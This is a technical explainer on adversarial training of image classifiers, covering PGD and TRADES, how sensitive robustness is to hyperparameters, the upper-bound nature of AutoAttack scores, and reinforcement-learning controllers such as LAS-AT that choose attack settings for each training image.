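# Reinforcement learning for tuning adversarial training, and the risk of optimising against a fixed attack

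## Adversarial training and the settings it depends on

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine learning model harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each input slightly so that the current model gets it wrong, and the model then learns from the altered input and its correct label. The results depend heavily on hyperparameters, which are settings such as the strength of the attack or the learning rate. Somebody has to choose these because the model doesn't learn them through gradient descent. Some researchers use a second learning system to choose them, and reward it when the trained model resists attack. But researchers nearly always measure robustness by attacking the model, and a model that withstands the attack used to measure it may still be fooled by a different one.

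Most of this work concerns image classifiers, usually tested on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat and truck.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that small changes can have a large effect because they add up across many input values. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker changes each of n values by ε, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the sum rises by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. With ε at 8/255 of the brightness range and m at 0.01, the sum rises by about 0.96, although each value changes by only about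 3% of the range. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way. An attack based on that assumption made one handwritten-digit classifier misread 89.4% of the altered images.

Whether a model counts as robust depends on what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In most work on adversarial training, the attacker's goal is to cause any wrong answer, and the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights ("white-box" access). The attacker can change the input only by a limited amount. An input x′ is an adversarial example for x if the model misclassifies x′ and d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d is a measure of distance and ε is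 the perturbation budget. The most common measure is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, each colour value on the 0–255 scale may move up or down by up to 8.

Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers are not restricted to small, bounded changes. They defend the restriction by arguing that a model which fails against such changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions too.

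### Training as a min-max problem

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, (x, y) is an input and its label drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, δ is the change to the input, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse.

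The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change to one input that raises the loss most under the current weights. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the average of those worst losses. In practice, the attack runs against the current weights for each batch of images, and stochastic gradient descent then takes one ordinary step on the altered images.

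The worst change shifts as the weights move, so it is not obvious that this should work. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that at an exact inner maximum, the ordinary gradient still gives a direction that lowers the whole objective. Mądry and colleagues admit that the theorem's conditions do not strictly hold, since common network units are not smooth and no practical attack finds the exact maximum. The loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily in their experiments.

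The formula contains one attack setting, ε. The others exist because nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, and an approximate search needs a step size and a stopping point.

### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the cheapest such search. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every value by the full budget in the direction of the gradient's sign:

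$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes k smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection Π pulls any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. PGD-10 means ten steps.

Suppose two pixel values are 100 and 200, the budget is 8, and the gradient is (0.3, −0.02). FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so it moves to (108, 192) in one step. PGD with a step size of 2 moves to (102, 198) and then (104, 196). Suppose the gradient there is (0.2, 0.05), so that the loss now rises as the second pixel gets brighter, and its signs stay the same from then on. PGD then moves to (106, 198), (108, 200) and (110, 202), and the projection returns the 110 to 108. PGD ends at (108, 202), which FGSM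 could not have reached because it computes the gradient only once.

The choice of attack matters a great deal when the attack supplies the training data. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large budget, the networks fitted the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and showed no robustness against PGD. But a stronger attack is not always better, as their very small networks trained against PGD ended up giving the same answer for every image.

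### The TRADES loss

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned that cost into something a practitioner can adjust. They split the robust error (the share of inputs that are wrong already or that some allowed change can make wrong) into two parts that add up exactly. One part is the inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. The other is the inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Their loss, TRADES, has one term for each, here in the form that *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, uses:

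$$L\big(f(x),y\big) + \beta\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean input. In the second, D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gives the same class probabilities for the clean and altered inputs and grows as those probabilities differ more. The label y does not appear in the second term, so the term rewards consistent predictions whether or not they are correct. The coefficient β (which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ) sets how much consistency counts relative to correctness.

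Zhang and colleagues give a toy case that shows both extremes. Inputs lie on a line, and the labels alternate in stripes ε wide. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attack can always push an input into the other class. A classifier that gives every input the same label is wrong half the time, but no attack can increase its error. The TRADES solution approaches the striped classifier as β shrinks towards zero and the constant one as β grows without limit.

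On CIFAR-10, with the small network ResNet-18 and a 20-step PGD attack as the test, they measured this:

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

Raising the value from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and reduces clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6 more points of robust accuracy and reduces clean accuracy by over 5 more. How far to raise it depends on how bad a clean error is compared with an error under attack, and someone has to write that judgement into any automatic search.

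The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy persists. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, reports that robust CIFAR-10 models reach 82–94% accuracy on clean images but only 27–64% under AutoAttack, a strong standard test. Robust models are substantially less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones, even when the two share an architecture. *Robust Alignment* (2026) proposes another method for easing the trade-off and compares it with nine from the previous five years.

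### Three groups of settings

The values below are typical for CIFAR-10. They come from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), except β, which comes from *SORA*.

| Group | Setting | What it governs | Typical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Budget ε | Largest change to any value | 8/255 |
| Attack | Step size α | Distance per PGD step | 2/255 |
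| Attack | Number of steps k | Length of the attack | 10 |
| Optimiser | Learning rate | Size of each weight update | 0.1, cut tenfold at epochs 75 and 90 of 100 |
| Optimiser | Batch size | Images per update | 128 |
| Optimiser | Weight decay | Pull of the weights towards zero | 0.0005 |
| Loss | β in TRADES | Weight of the robustness term | 6 |

*LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "attack strategy" for one combination of budget, step size and number of steps. These settings only make sense together. For example, ten steps of size 2 can cover a distance of 20, well beyond a budget of 8, and the surplus lets PGD change direction along the way.

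Adversarial training uses the same kinds of optimiser settings as other neural network training, but their effects differ. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows a ResNet-18 whose robust test accuracy jumps just after the first learning rate cut and then declines for the rest of training, a pattern known as robust overfitting. The timing of learning rate cuts and the stopping point are therefore settings too.

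Before TRADES, Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the clean and adversarial losses with equal weight, and they reported that this first guess worked well enough that they tried no other weights. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2023) varied a related setting, the share of adversarial examples in each batch, from 30% to 100%, following a tuning study by Duesterwald and colleagues.

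### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can check every change, because even in whole brightness steps, a budget of 8 allows up to 17 levels for each of 3,072 values. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard. So evaluators run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly.

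A successful attack is conclusive, because it produces an altered image within the budget that fools the model. A failed attack shows only that this search, with these settings, found nothing. Robust accuracy under any particular attack can therefore lie above the true figure and never below it. (Certified methods prove lower bounds instead, but these often fall far short of the truth.)

Mądry and colleagues tested the same trained CIFAR-10 network on clean images and under increasingly strong attacks. It scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 (the attack it was trained against), and 45.8% under PGD-20. Each stronger attack gave a tighter upper bound on the network's robust accuracy.

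Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack so that evaluators would no longer have to tune the attack themselves. It contains four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm with a different loss, which does not change when a network multiplies all its output scores by a constant;
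- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer;
- Square Attack, which relies on random search and needs no gradients.

The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that survived the earlier ones, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four.

Croce and Hein tried AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defences. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded 10 points. The model from Mądry and colleagues fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Leaderboards still use AutoAttack widely, but its figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein themselves offered it as a "minimal test" for new defences.

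### How much the settings matter

By 2020, benchmarks had found that plain PGD training, when stopped early, matched almost all the later improvements to it. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) looked for the reason in the implementation details. They tabulated the settings of 21 methods and found little agreement. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256, training runs lasted from 30 to 300 passes over the data, and weight decay took three different values.

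Weight decay turned out to matter most. With everything else fixed, a larger network (WRN-34-10) gave these accuracies:

| Weight decay | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |

Changing the weight decay can raise accuracy under AutoAttack by almost 6 points while barely affecting clean accuracy. Clean accuracy alone therefore gives little reason to prefer one value over another, so a search over these settings has to measure robustness at some point.

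TRADES also improved when Pang and colleagues raised its weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 and kept the rest of the original configuration. Its AutoAttack accuracy rose from 51.85% to 54.64%. Settings also interact. With ResNet-18, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 cut PGD-10 accuracy from 53.58% to 50.69%, and quadrupling the learning rate brought it back to 53.36%.

These results are for CIFAR-10, and Pang and colleagues warn that they may not carry over to other datasets. Practitioners also already know them, and the 2026 configuration in the table of settings uses the weight decay and batch size that Pang and colleagues recommended. A fair test of an automatic tuner therefore compares it with this tuned default, since beating the less carefully tuned settings of 2018 or 2019 would show little.

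Another of their experiments, directly relevant to automatic search, tested a published variant of adversarial training that stops PGD early, so that the network trains on milder adversarial examples. With one schedule, ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose by 4 points, from 82.52% to 86.56%. Its accuracy fell by only 0.4 points under PGD-10, from 53.58% to 53.22%, but by 2.5 points under AutoAttack, from 48.51% to 46.04%, so the trade-off looks much better when robustness is measured with PGD-10 alone.

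## Choosing training settings as a reinforcement learning problem

Someone who tunes adversarial training by hand picks settings, trains a model, measures its clean and robust accuracy, and uses the results to pick better ones. Reinforcement learning can automate this loop. An agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. Here the agent is a controller, often a small neural network, that chooses settings for training the target network (the model that should become robust).

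### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process, whose parts map onto training as follows.

| Term | General meaning | In adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| State | What the agent knows when it chooses | Training statistics, such as the epoch, the current losses and recent accuracy |
| Action | What the agent chooses | Values for one or more settings, such as ε, the number of attack steps or the learning rate |
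| Transition | How the action changes the state | A stretch of training with those settings, which changes the target network's weights |
| Reward | The number the agent tries to increase | A mix of clean and robust accuracy on validation images |
| Policy | The rule that gives each action a probability in each state | The controller |
| Episode | One sequence of choices from start to finish | Often one full training run |

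A simple reward is

$$R = w\,A_{\text{clean}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{robust}}$$

where the two A terms are accuracies and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight largely decides which settings win. Among the four β values in the TRADES table above, robust accuracy alone would favour β = 5, equal weights would favour β = 2, and a weight of 0.8 on clean accuracy would narrowly favour β = 1.

Robust accuracy also depends on the scoring attack, the attack used to measure robustness for the reward. It needs its own settings, which the controller cannot change. Otherwise, a controller that chooses ε could raise its reward by choosing a small ε, since a weaker attack causes fewer misclassifications.

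Nobody can write down the transition function for a neural network's training. In *Towards White-box Benchmarks for Algorithm Control*, Biedenkapp, Bozkurt and colleagues (2019) point out that reinforcement learning does not need it, because the agent can learn directly from the states and rewards it observes.

### One choice per run, per epoch or per image

A controller can act on very different time scales. *Hyp-RL* (Jomaa, Grabocka and Schmidt-Thieme, 2019) uses one that chooses once per training run, so an episode is a series of runs. The state consists of 16 statistics that describe the dataset, such as its size and skewness, and a list of every configuration tried so far with its result. The action is to choose the next configuration from a grid of 2,916. The reward is the negative of the validation loss. An episode ends when the budget runs out or when the controller picks the same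 configuration twice in a row.

The Hyp-RL controller is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each possible action. Jomaa and colleagues tuned ordinary classifiers, but the same design would work for robust ones if the reward included robust accuracy.

A controller can also change the settings during training, for example after every epoch or weight update. In *Automated Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Adriaensen, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2022) study this problem for algorithms in general. They look for a policy that chooses a configuration based on the algorithm's current state and the problem it is working on, so that the algorithm performs as well as possible on average across many problems. The algorithm must pause at known points where its settings can change, as neural network training does. The usual learning rate schedule, which cuts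 the rate at fixed epochs, is a hand-written dynamic policy.

A fixed setting is the special case in which the policy gives the same action in every state. The best dynamic policy therefore can't be worse than the best fixed setting, but it can be much harder to find. With three options for ε and 100 epochs, there are three fixed settings and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible schedules.

Following a 2016 experiment by Daniel and colleagues, Adriaensen and colleagues tested the idea on the learning rate in ordinary training, without an attacker. Their policy was a formula with five adjustable numbers that computed the learning rate from four training statistics. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it clearly beat the best fixed learning rate. On CIFAR-10, it matched or beat the best fixed rate for the first 1,000 updates but did not reach the best final result. They had tuned the formula on small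 networks and subsets of MNIST, so CIFAR-10 was a harder test of whether it generalised.

Jia and colleagues work on the finest scale. Their LAS-AT method has a controller choose an attack strategy for each training image.

### When the problem is only a bandit

Some of these problems are simpler than the general reinforcement learning problem. In a bandit problem, the agent makes one choice, gets its reward immediately and starts again, and the choice doesn't affect later rounds. McGill University's lecture slides *Multi-arm Bandits* explain that in a contextual bandit, the agent also observes something before it chooses, but the reward is still immediate.

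Choosing one fixed ε per run for one dataset is a bandit problem if every run starts from fresh weights. Hyp-RL is close to a bandit problem, since its reward depends only on the dataset and the configuration. The order of trials matters only because earlier results help the controller make later choices.

Choosing settings per epoch is a sequential problem, because a weak attack in epoch 10 might raise the accuracy measured straight afterwards but leave the network less robust at epoch 100. The controller has to learn which of its hundred choices contributed to the final result. A designer can avoid this by rewarding each choice with the accuracy just after it, which turns the problem into a contextual bandit, but the controller then learns to favour short-term gains. Choosing per image raises the same issue, because training on each altered image changes the weights used for later images.

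### Why gradients do not reach the settings

The target network learns by gradient descent, but two problems make it hard to tune the training settings the same way. First, the number of PGD steps must be a whole number, so robustness has no derivative with respect to it. Second, accuracy changes only when the prediction for some image switches between right and wrong, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, even for a continuous setting such as the learning rate.

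The budget ε is easier to optimise with gradients. In the FGSM formula, the derivative of the altered image with respect to ε is the sign of the gradient, so a smooth loss has a usable slope with respect to ε. But Jia and colleagues' controller samples each attack setting from a list of options, and an ordinary gradient cannot pass through random sampling.

Even where the gradient exists, computing a setting's effect on final robustness means differentiating through thousands of weight updates. Adriaensen and colleagues note that researchers in meta-learning (learning how to learn) routinely do this. They also warn that it can take too much computation, and that a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, which may not help predict the effect of a change large enough to be useful.

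### The REINFORCE estimator

REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, avoids these obstacles by differentiating the probability of each choice instead of its result. This works even when the choice is discrete, because its probability varies smoothly with the controller's parameters.

Take the case of one choice per run. Let φ be the controller's parameters (θ already stands for the target network's weights), π_φ(a) the probability of choosing setting a, and R(a) the average reward that a earns. The controller should maximise its expected reward:

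$$J(\phi)=\sum_a \pi_\phi(a)\,R(a)$$

The reward for a given setting does not depend on φ, so only the probabilities need differentiating:

$$\nabla_\phi J=\sum_a R(a)\,\nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(a)$$

Computing this sum directly would mean training a model with every possible setting. The derivative of a logarithm offers a way out. Since ∇log π = ∇π / π, it follows that ∇π = π ∇log π, and therefore

$$\nabla_\phi J=\sum_a \pi_\phi(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(a)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\phi}\big[R(a)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(a)\big]$$

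The right-hand side is an average over the controller's choices, so a sample can estimate it. The controller draws one setting, the target network trains with it, and the reward multiplies the gradient of that setting's log-probability. This estimate doesn't require differentiating R, and *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) points out that R need not even be continuous. Statisticians call this method the score function estimator or the likelihood ratio method.

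Most versions subtract a baseline b, such as the average of past rewards, from the reward. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(a)\big]=b\sum_a\nabla_\phi\pi_\phi(a)=b\,\nabla_\phi 1=0$$

The update, with step size η, is then

$$\phi\leftarrow\phi+\eta\,\big(R(a)-b\big)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(a)$$

When the controller makes many choices in an episode, the update sums one such term per choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this version, which replaces R(a) with the total reward from each choice onwards. The derivation still needs no model of training. The probability of an episode is the product of the controller's probabilities and the transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The transition terms do not contain φ, so their derivatives with respect to φ are zero.

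The estimator is correct on average, but a single estimate can be far off. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) notes that practitioners often prefer slightly biased estimators for this reason. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method that builds on REINFORCE, limits how far one update can move the probabilities.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A controller chooses ε for a whole training run from 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255. It keeps one number per option, called a logit, and computes the probabilities with the softmax function:

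$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{H_a}}{\sum_c e^{H_c}}$$

All three logits H start at zero, so each option has a probability of 1/3. For a softmax, the gradient of the log-probability is simple, and the update becomes the one in the University of Edinburgh's lecture slides on bandits:

$$H_c\leftarrow H_c+\eta\,(R-b)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[c=a]-\pi(c)\big)$$

The term **1**[c = a] is 1 for the option that the controller drew and 0 for the others.

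Suppose the controller draws 8/255, and the trained network earns a reward of 0.51 against a baseline of 0.48. With a step size of 10, the factor η(R − b) is 10 × 0.03 = 0.3.

| ε | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.3 × (0 − 1/3) = −0.1 | 0.30 |
| 8/255 | 0.3 × (1 − 1/3) = +0.2 | 0.40 |
| 12/255 | 0.3 × (0 − 1/3) = −0.1 | 0.30 |

The probability of choosing 8/255 rises from 0.33 to about 0.40. If the controller had instead drawn 12/255 and earned 0.45, the probability of 12/255 would have fallen to 0.27.

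Without the baseline, the factor would be 10 × 0.51 = 5.1, and a single draw would raise the probability of 8/255 to about 0.99. The same would happen to whichever option the controller drew first, good or bad, because accuracies are never negative. A smaller step size would reduce the effect, but every draw would still make the chosen option more likely. With the baseline, an option becomes more likely only when its result is better than average. Even so, a margin of 0.03 may be partly luck, since two runs with the same settings rarely score the same.

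### Other ways to search

Random search draws settings from a range and keeps the best. It doesn't use the results of earlier trials, but it's simple and all its trials can run at once. Bayesian optimisation fits a surrogate model to the trials so far. The surrogate predicts the score of each untried configuration and how uncertain that prediction is, and a fixed formula then picks the next trial by weighing promising configurations against uncertain ones. It usually needs some random trials first, so that the surrogate has data to fit. Population-based training runs many copies of the model in parallel. From time to time it replaces the worst copies with duplicates of the best and slightly alters the duplicates' settings.

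| Method | Can settings change during a run? | Does it reuse experience from other tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | No | No |
| Bayesian optimisation | Not usually | Only in some versions |
| Population-based training | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, if the controller acts during the run | Yes, if it has practised on other tasks |

These categories overlap. Adriaensen and colleagues tuned their learning rate formula with SMAC, a Bayesian optimisation tool, so a dynamic policy doesn't require reinforcement learning. The case for reinforcement learning is that it uses more of the information from each run. A black-box method such as SMAC gets a single score at the end, whereas a reinforcement learning agent can observe the state and reward after every step. This should matter most when each run takes a lot of compute, as in adversarial training. However, Adriaensen and colleagues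 warn that step-by-step rewards can be misleading when the real benefit comes late, and that optimisation methods are simpler and have fewer ways to fail.

Biedenkapp and colleagues compared the two approaches on artificial tasks in which the agent has to learn a sequence of correct actions. With five steps and five options per step, SMAC (a black-box search method) found the perfect sequence after about 100 episodes, while Q-learning (a standard reinforcement learning method) took about 900. With 32 steps and six options, Q-learning needed about 200 episodes, while SMAC still had roughly 30% of the actions wrong after 100,000. This suggests using black-box search for a handful of choices and reinforcement learning for a long schedule. However, both tasks gave an exact reward after every step, which adversarial training does not.

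The results also depend on the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm and its settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested two algorithms for controlling one parameter of an evolutionary algorithm, on a problem for which theorists had derived a very good policy. A variant of DQN matched that policy, but only after the researchers adjusted its rewards and stopped discounting future ones. PPO did not find a good policy even after they tuned its hyperparameters.

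### Hyp-RL and its re-test

Jomaa and colleagues tested Hyp-RL on 50 small classification datasets. On datasets it had not trained on, it found better configurations than random search and two versions of Bayesian optimisation, and it led from the first trial. But it did only about as well as F-MLP, a surrogate-based method that also learns from other datasets. The advantage may therefore come from reusing experience rather than from reinforcement learning. Hyp-RL chose its next trial much faster than F-MLP, but that matters little when each trial takes hours.

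Gathering the experience also took a lot of computation. Jomaa and colleagues evaluated all 2,916 configurations on each of the 50 datasets in advance, 145,800 combinations in total, so that the controller could train by looking up results. This was feasible because the networks were tiny.

*Investigating the transferability of Reinforcement learning-based Hyperparameter optimisation methods*, a recent bachelor thesis by Richtr at Leiden University, re-tested the approach on a different problem, tuning simple reinforcement learning agents that store their knowledge in a table instead of a neural network. Richtr trained two controllers, one with DQN as in Hyp-RL and one with PPO, to choose each agent's learning rate and exploration rate (how often it acts at random) from a grid of 42 combinations. Richtr then compared them with random search and Bayesian optimisation on two small mazes and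 a simulation of sepsis treatment in intensive care, none of which the controllers had practised on. Each method had 10 trials, and then 50, with five repetitions. The table gives the average score of the best configuration found.

| Environment | Trials | Random search | Bayesian optimisation | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple maze | 10 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simple maze | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
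| Complex maze | 10 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| Complex maze | 50 | 1.74 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.73 |
| Sepsis | 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis | 50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With 10 trials, the learned controllers clearly outperformed the other two methods in the complex maze. They typically needed three trials to come within 5% of the best score, while the other methods needed seven. With 50 trials, random search caught up. In the sepsis environment, almost any configuration worked equally well, so no method had an advantage.

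Richtr concludes that learned controllers are most useful when trials are few, but the comparison at 10 trials is weaker than it looks. Random search and Bayesian optimisation ended with identical best configurations, to three decimal places, in all five repetitions and all three environments. Bayesian optimisation was evidently still running its initial random trials, so the 10-trial results compare the controllers only with random search.

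The methods also searched different ranges. The controllers' grid stopped at a learning rate of 0.5 and an exploration rate of 0.6, while the other two methods tried values close to 1 for both. Half of the grid's learning rates were 0.05 or lower, and in the complex maze every configuration the controllers settled on had a learning rate that low. Some of their early lead may therefore come from a well-chosen grid. The lead is due to two of the five repetitions, in which random search did badly. In the other three, random search scored between 1.70 and 1.76, about the same as the controllers.

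Few people can do more than a handful of full adversarial training runs, so a method that finds good settings within three trials would be valuable. But a Hyp-RL controller learns to do this from many earlier results on similar tasks, and for adversarial training each of those results would itself require a full run.

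## Strategy networks that choose an attack for each image

LAS-AT picks an attack strategy for each training image. ASTrA applies the same design to unlabelled images, and A2 has a similar goal but uses gradient descent instead of REINFORCE. All three methods raise accuracy under AutoAttack, but it is less clear whether the gain comes from learning which attack suits which image or from training the target network on stronger and more varied attacks.

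### One round of LAS-AT

LAS-AT trains two networks side by side. The target network is an ordinary image classifier. The controller, which Jia and colleagues call the strategy network, is a second image network (a ResNet-18) with three output layers, one each for the budget ε, the step size and the number of steps. A round of training goes like this:

1. The strategy network takes a clean image and assigns a probability to every option for each setting. The options for ε run from 3/255 to 15/255, those for the step size from 1/255 to 6/255, and those for the number of steps from 3 to 15.
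2. The algorithm draws one value for each setting. If the options are whole numbers, this gives 13 × 6 × 13 = 1,014 possible strategies.
3. PGD attacks the current target network with the drawn strategy and produces an adversarial example.
4. Once a batch of 128 images has gone through this, the target network takes one gradient step on the altered images.
5. After every 40 of those steps, REINFORCE updates the strategy network, so that strategies with a higher reward become more likely for similar images.

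The strategy network's only input is the image, without the epoch, the target network's loss or any other information about training. The strategy for a given image therefore changes during training only because the strategy network's own weights change. Those weights are updated fairly rarely. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 110 epochs amount to about 43,000 updates of the target network and only about 1,100 of the strategy network.

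LAS-AT rewards each choice immediately, so this is a contextual bandit, with the bias towards short-term gains that the previous section described.

### Three terms in the reward

Let x_a be the adversarial example that the drawn strategy produced, and θ the target network's current weights. The algorithm takes one trial gradient step on x_a and calls the resulting weights θ̂. With the weights that Jia and colleagues settled on, the reward is

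$$R = L(\theta, x_a, y)\;-\;2\,L(\hat\theta, x_{\text{fixed}}, y)\;-\;4\,L(\hat\theta, x, y)$$

- The first term is the current model's loss on the example. It rewards strategies that fool the target network.
- The second term attacks the updated model with a fixed attack, PGD-10 with ε at 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, and subtracts the loss. It rewards strategies that leave the model better able to resist that attack.
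- The third term subtracts the updated model's loss on the clean image. It rewards strategies that preserve clean accuracy.

Only the first term makes the two networks competitors, as Jia and colleagues describe them. The other two terms reward the strategy network for helping the target network.

The reward measures robustness only as resistance to the fixed attack in its second term. In their supplementary material, Jia and colleagues tried three other scoring attacks: PGD-20, PGD-50 and C&W, Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack, which uses a different loss. Accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 53.58% and 53.75%. This is somewhat reassuring, but all four scoring attacks are closely related gradient methods.

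The first term probably has the most influence on which strategy gets the highest reward. One gradient step barely changes a network, so the second and third terms should be nearly the same whichever strategy the algorithm drew. The first term can differ a lot between a weak attack and a strong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak strategy produces a loss of 1.2 on its own example, and the updated model then has a loss of 1.30 under the fixed attack and 0.60 on the clean image. The reward is 1.2 − 2.6 − 2.4 = −3.8. A strong strategy might give 1.9, 1.29 and 0.62, for a reward of about −3.2. Its reward is higher almost entirely because of the first term, even though the loss on the clean image is slightly worse.

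### Results on CIFAR-10

LAS-AT only changes how the training examples are made, so it can be added to other methods. Jia and colleagues added it to PGD training, to TRADES and to adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. These are their results with the larger network, WRN-34-10:

| Method | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
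|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.17 | 56.07 | 51.69 |
| with LAS | 86.23 | 57.64 | 53.58 |
| TRADES | 85.72 | 56.75 | 53.40 |
| with LAS | 85.24 | 58.01 | 54.15 |
| AWP | 85.57 | 58.92 | 53.90 |
| with LAS | 87.74 | 61.09 | 55.52 |

For AWP, the gain is 2.2 points under PGD-10 and 1.6 under AutoAttack, and, unusually, clean accuracy rises by 2.2 points as well.

Most of the gain remains under AutoAttack, which a high PGD-10 score doesn't guarantee. The same comparison includes GAIRAT, a method that gives some training images more weight than others. GAIRAT scores 60.64% under PGD-10, almost as high as AWP with LAS, but only 40.30% under AutoAttack.

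LAS also helps on other datasets. Under AutoAttack, adding it to AWP raises accuracy by 1.9 points on CIFAR-100, 1.1 on Tiny ImageNet and 2.8 on a set of German traffic signs. On ImageNet, adding it to PGD training raises accuracy by 1.3 points. On CIFAR-10, the margin is much smaller against the strongest model of the time trained without extra data, a very large network from Gowal and colleagues. That model scored 57.20%, and AWP with LAS scored 57.61% with the same architecture.

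Some of these gains shrink or disappear against well-tuned baselines. Pang and colleagues had already reached 52.19% under AutoAttack with plain PGD training on WRN-34-10, which leaves LAS-AT ahead by 1.4 points instead of 1.9. For TRADES, they got 54.64% by raising the weight decay to 0.0005, whereas TRADES with LAS used the old value of 0.0002 and reached 54.15%. These comparisons are rough because other details of the set-up can differ between papers, but raising the weight decay seems to have helped TRADES at least as much as the strategy network did.

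### Testing the reward terms one at a time

Jia and colleagues also trained the smaller ResNet-18 with different parts of the reward switched on. The first row below, PGD training with a fixed attack, comes from a separate experiment that did not include AutoAttack.

| Reward | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed attack) | 82.56 | 53.15 | – |
| First term only | 81.83 | 53.88 | 49.06 |
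| First and second | 81.54 | 53.98 | 49.34 |
| First and third | 81.90 | 53.89 | 49.20 |
| All three | 82.30 | 54.29 | 49.89 |

Under PGD-10, the full method gains 1.14 points over the fixed attack. Training the strategy network with only the first term, which rewards fooling the current model, gains 0.73 points, nearly two thirds of the total.

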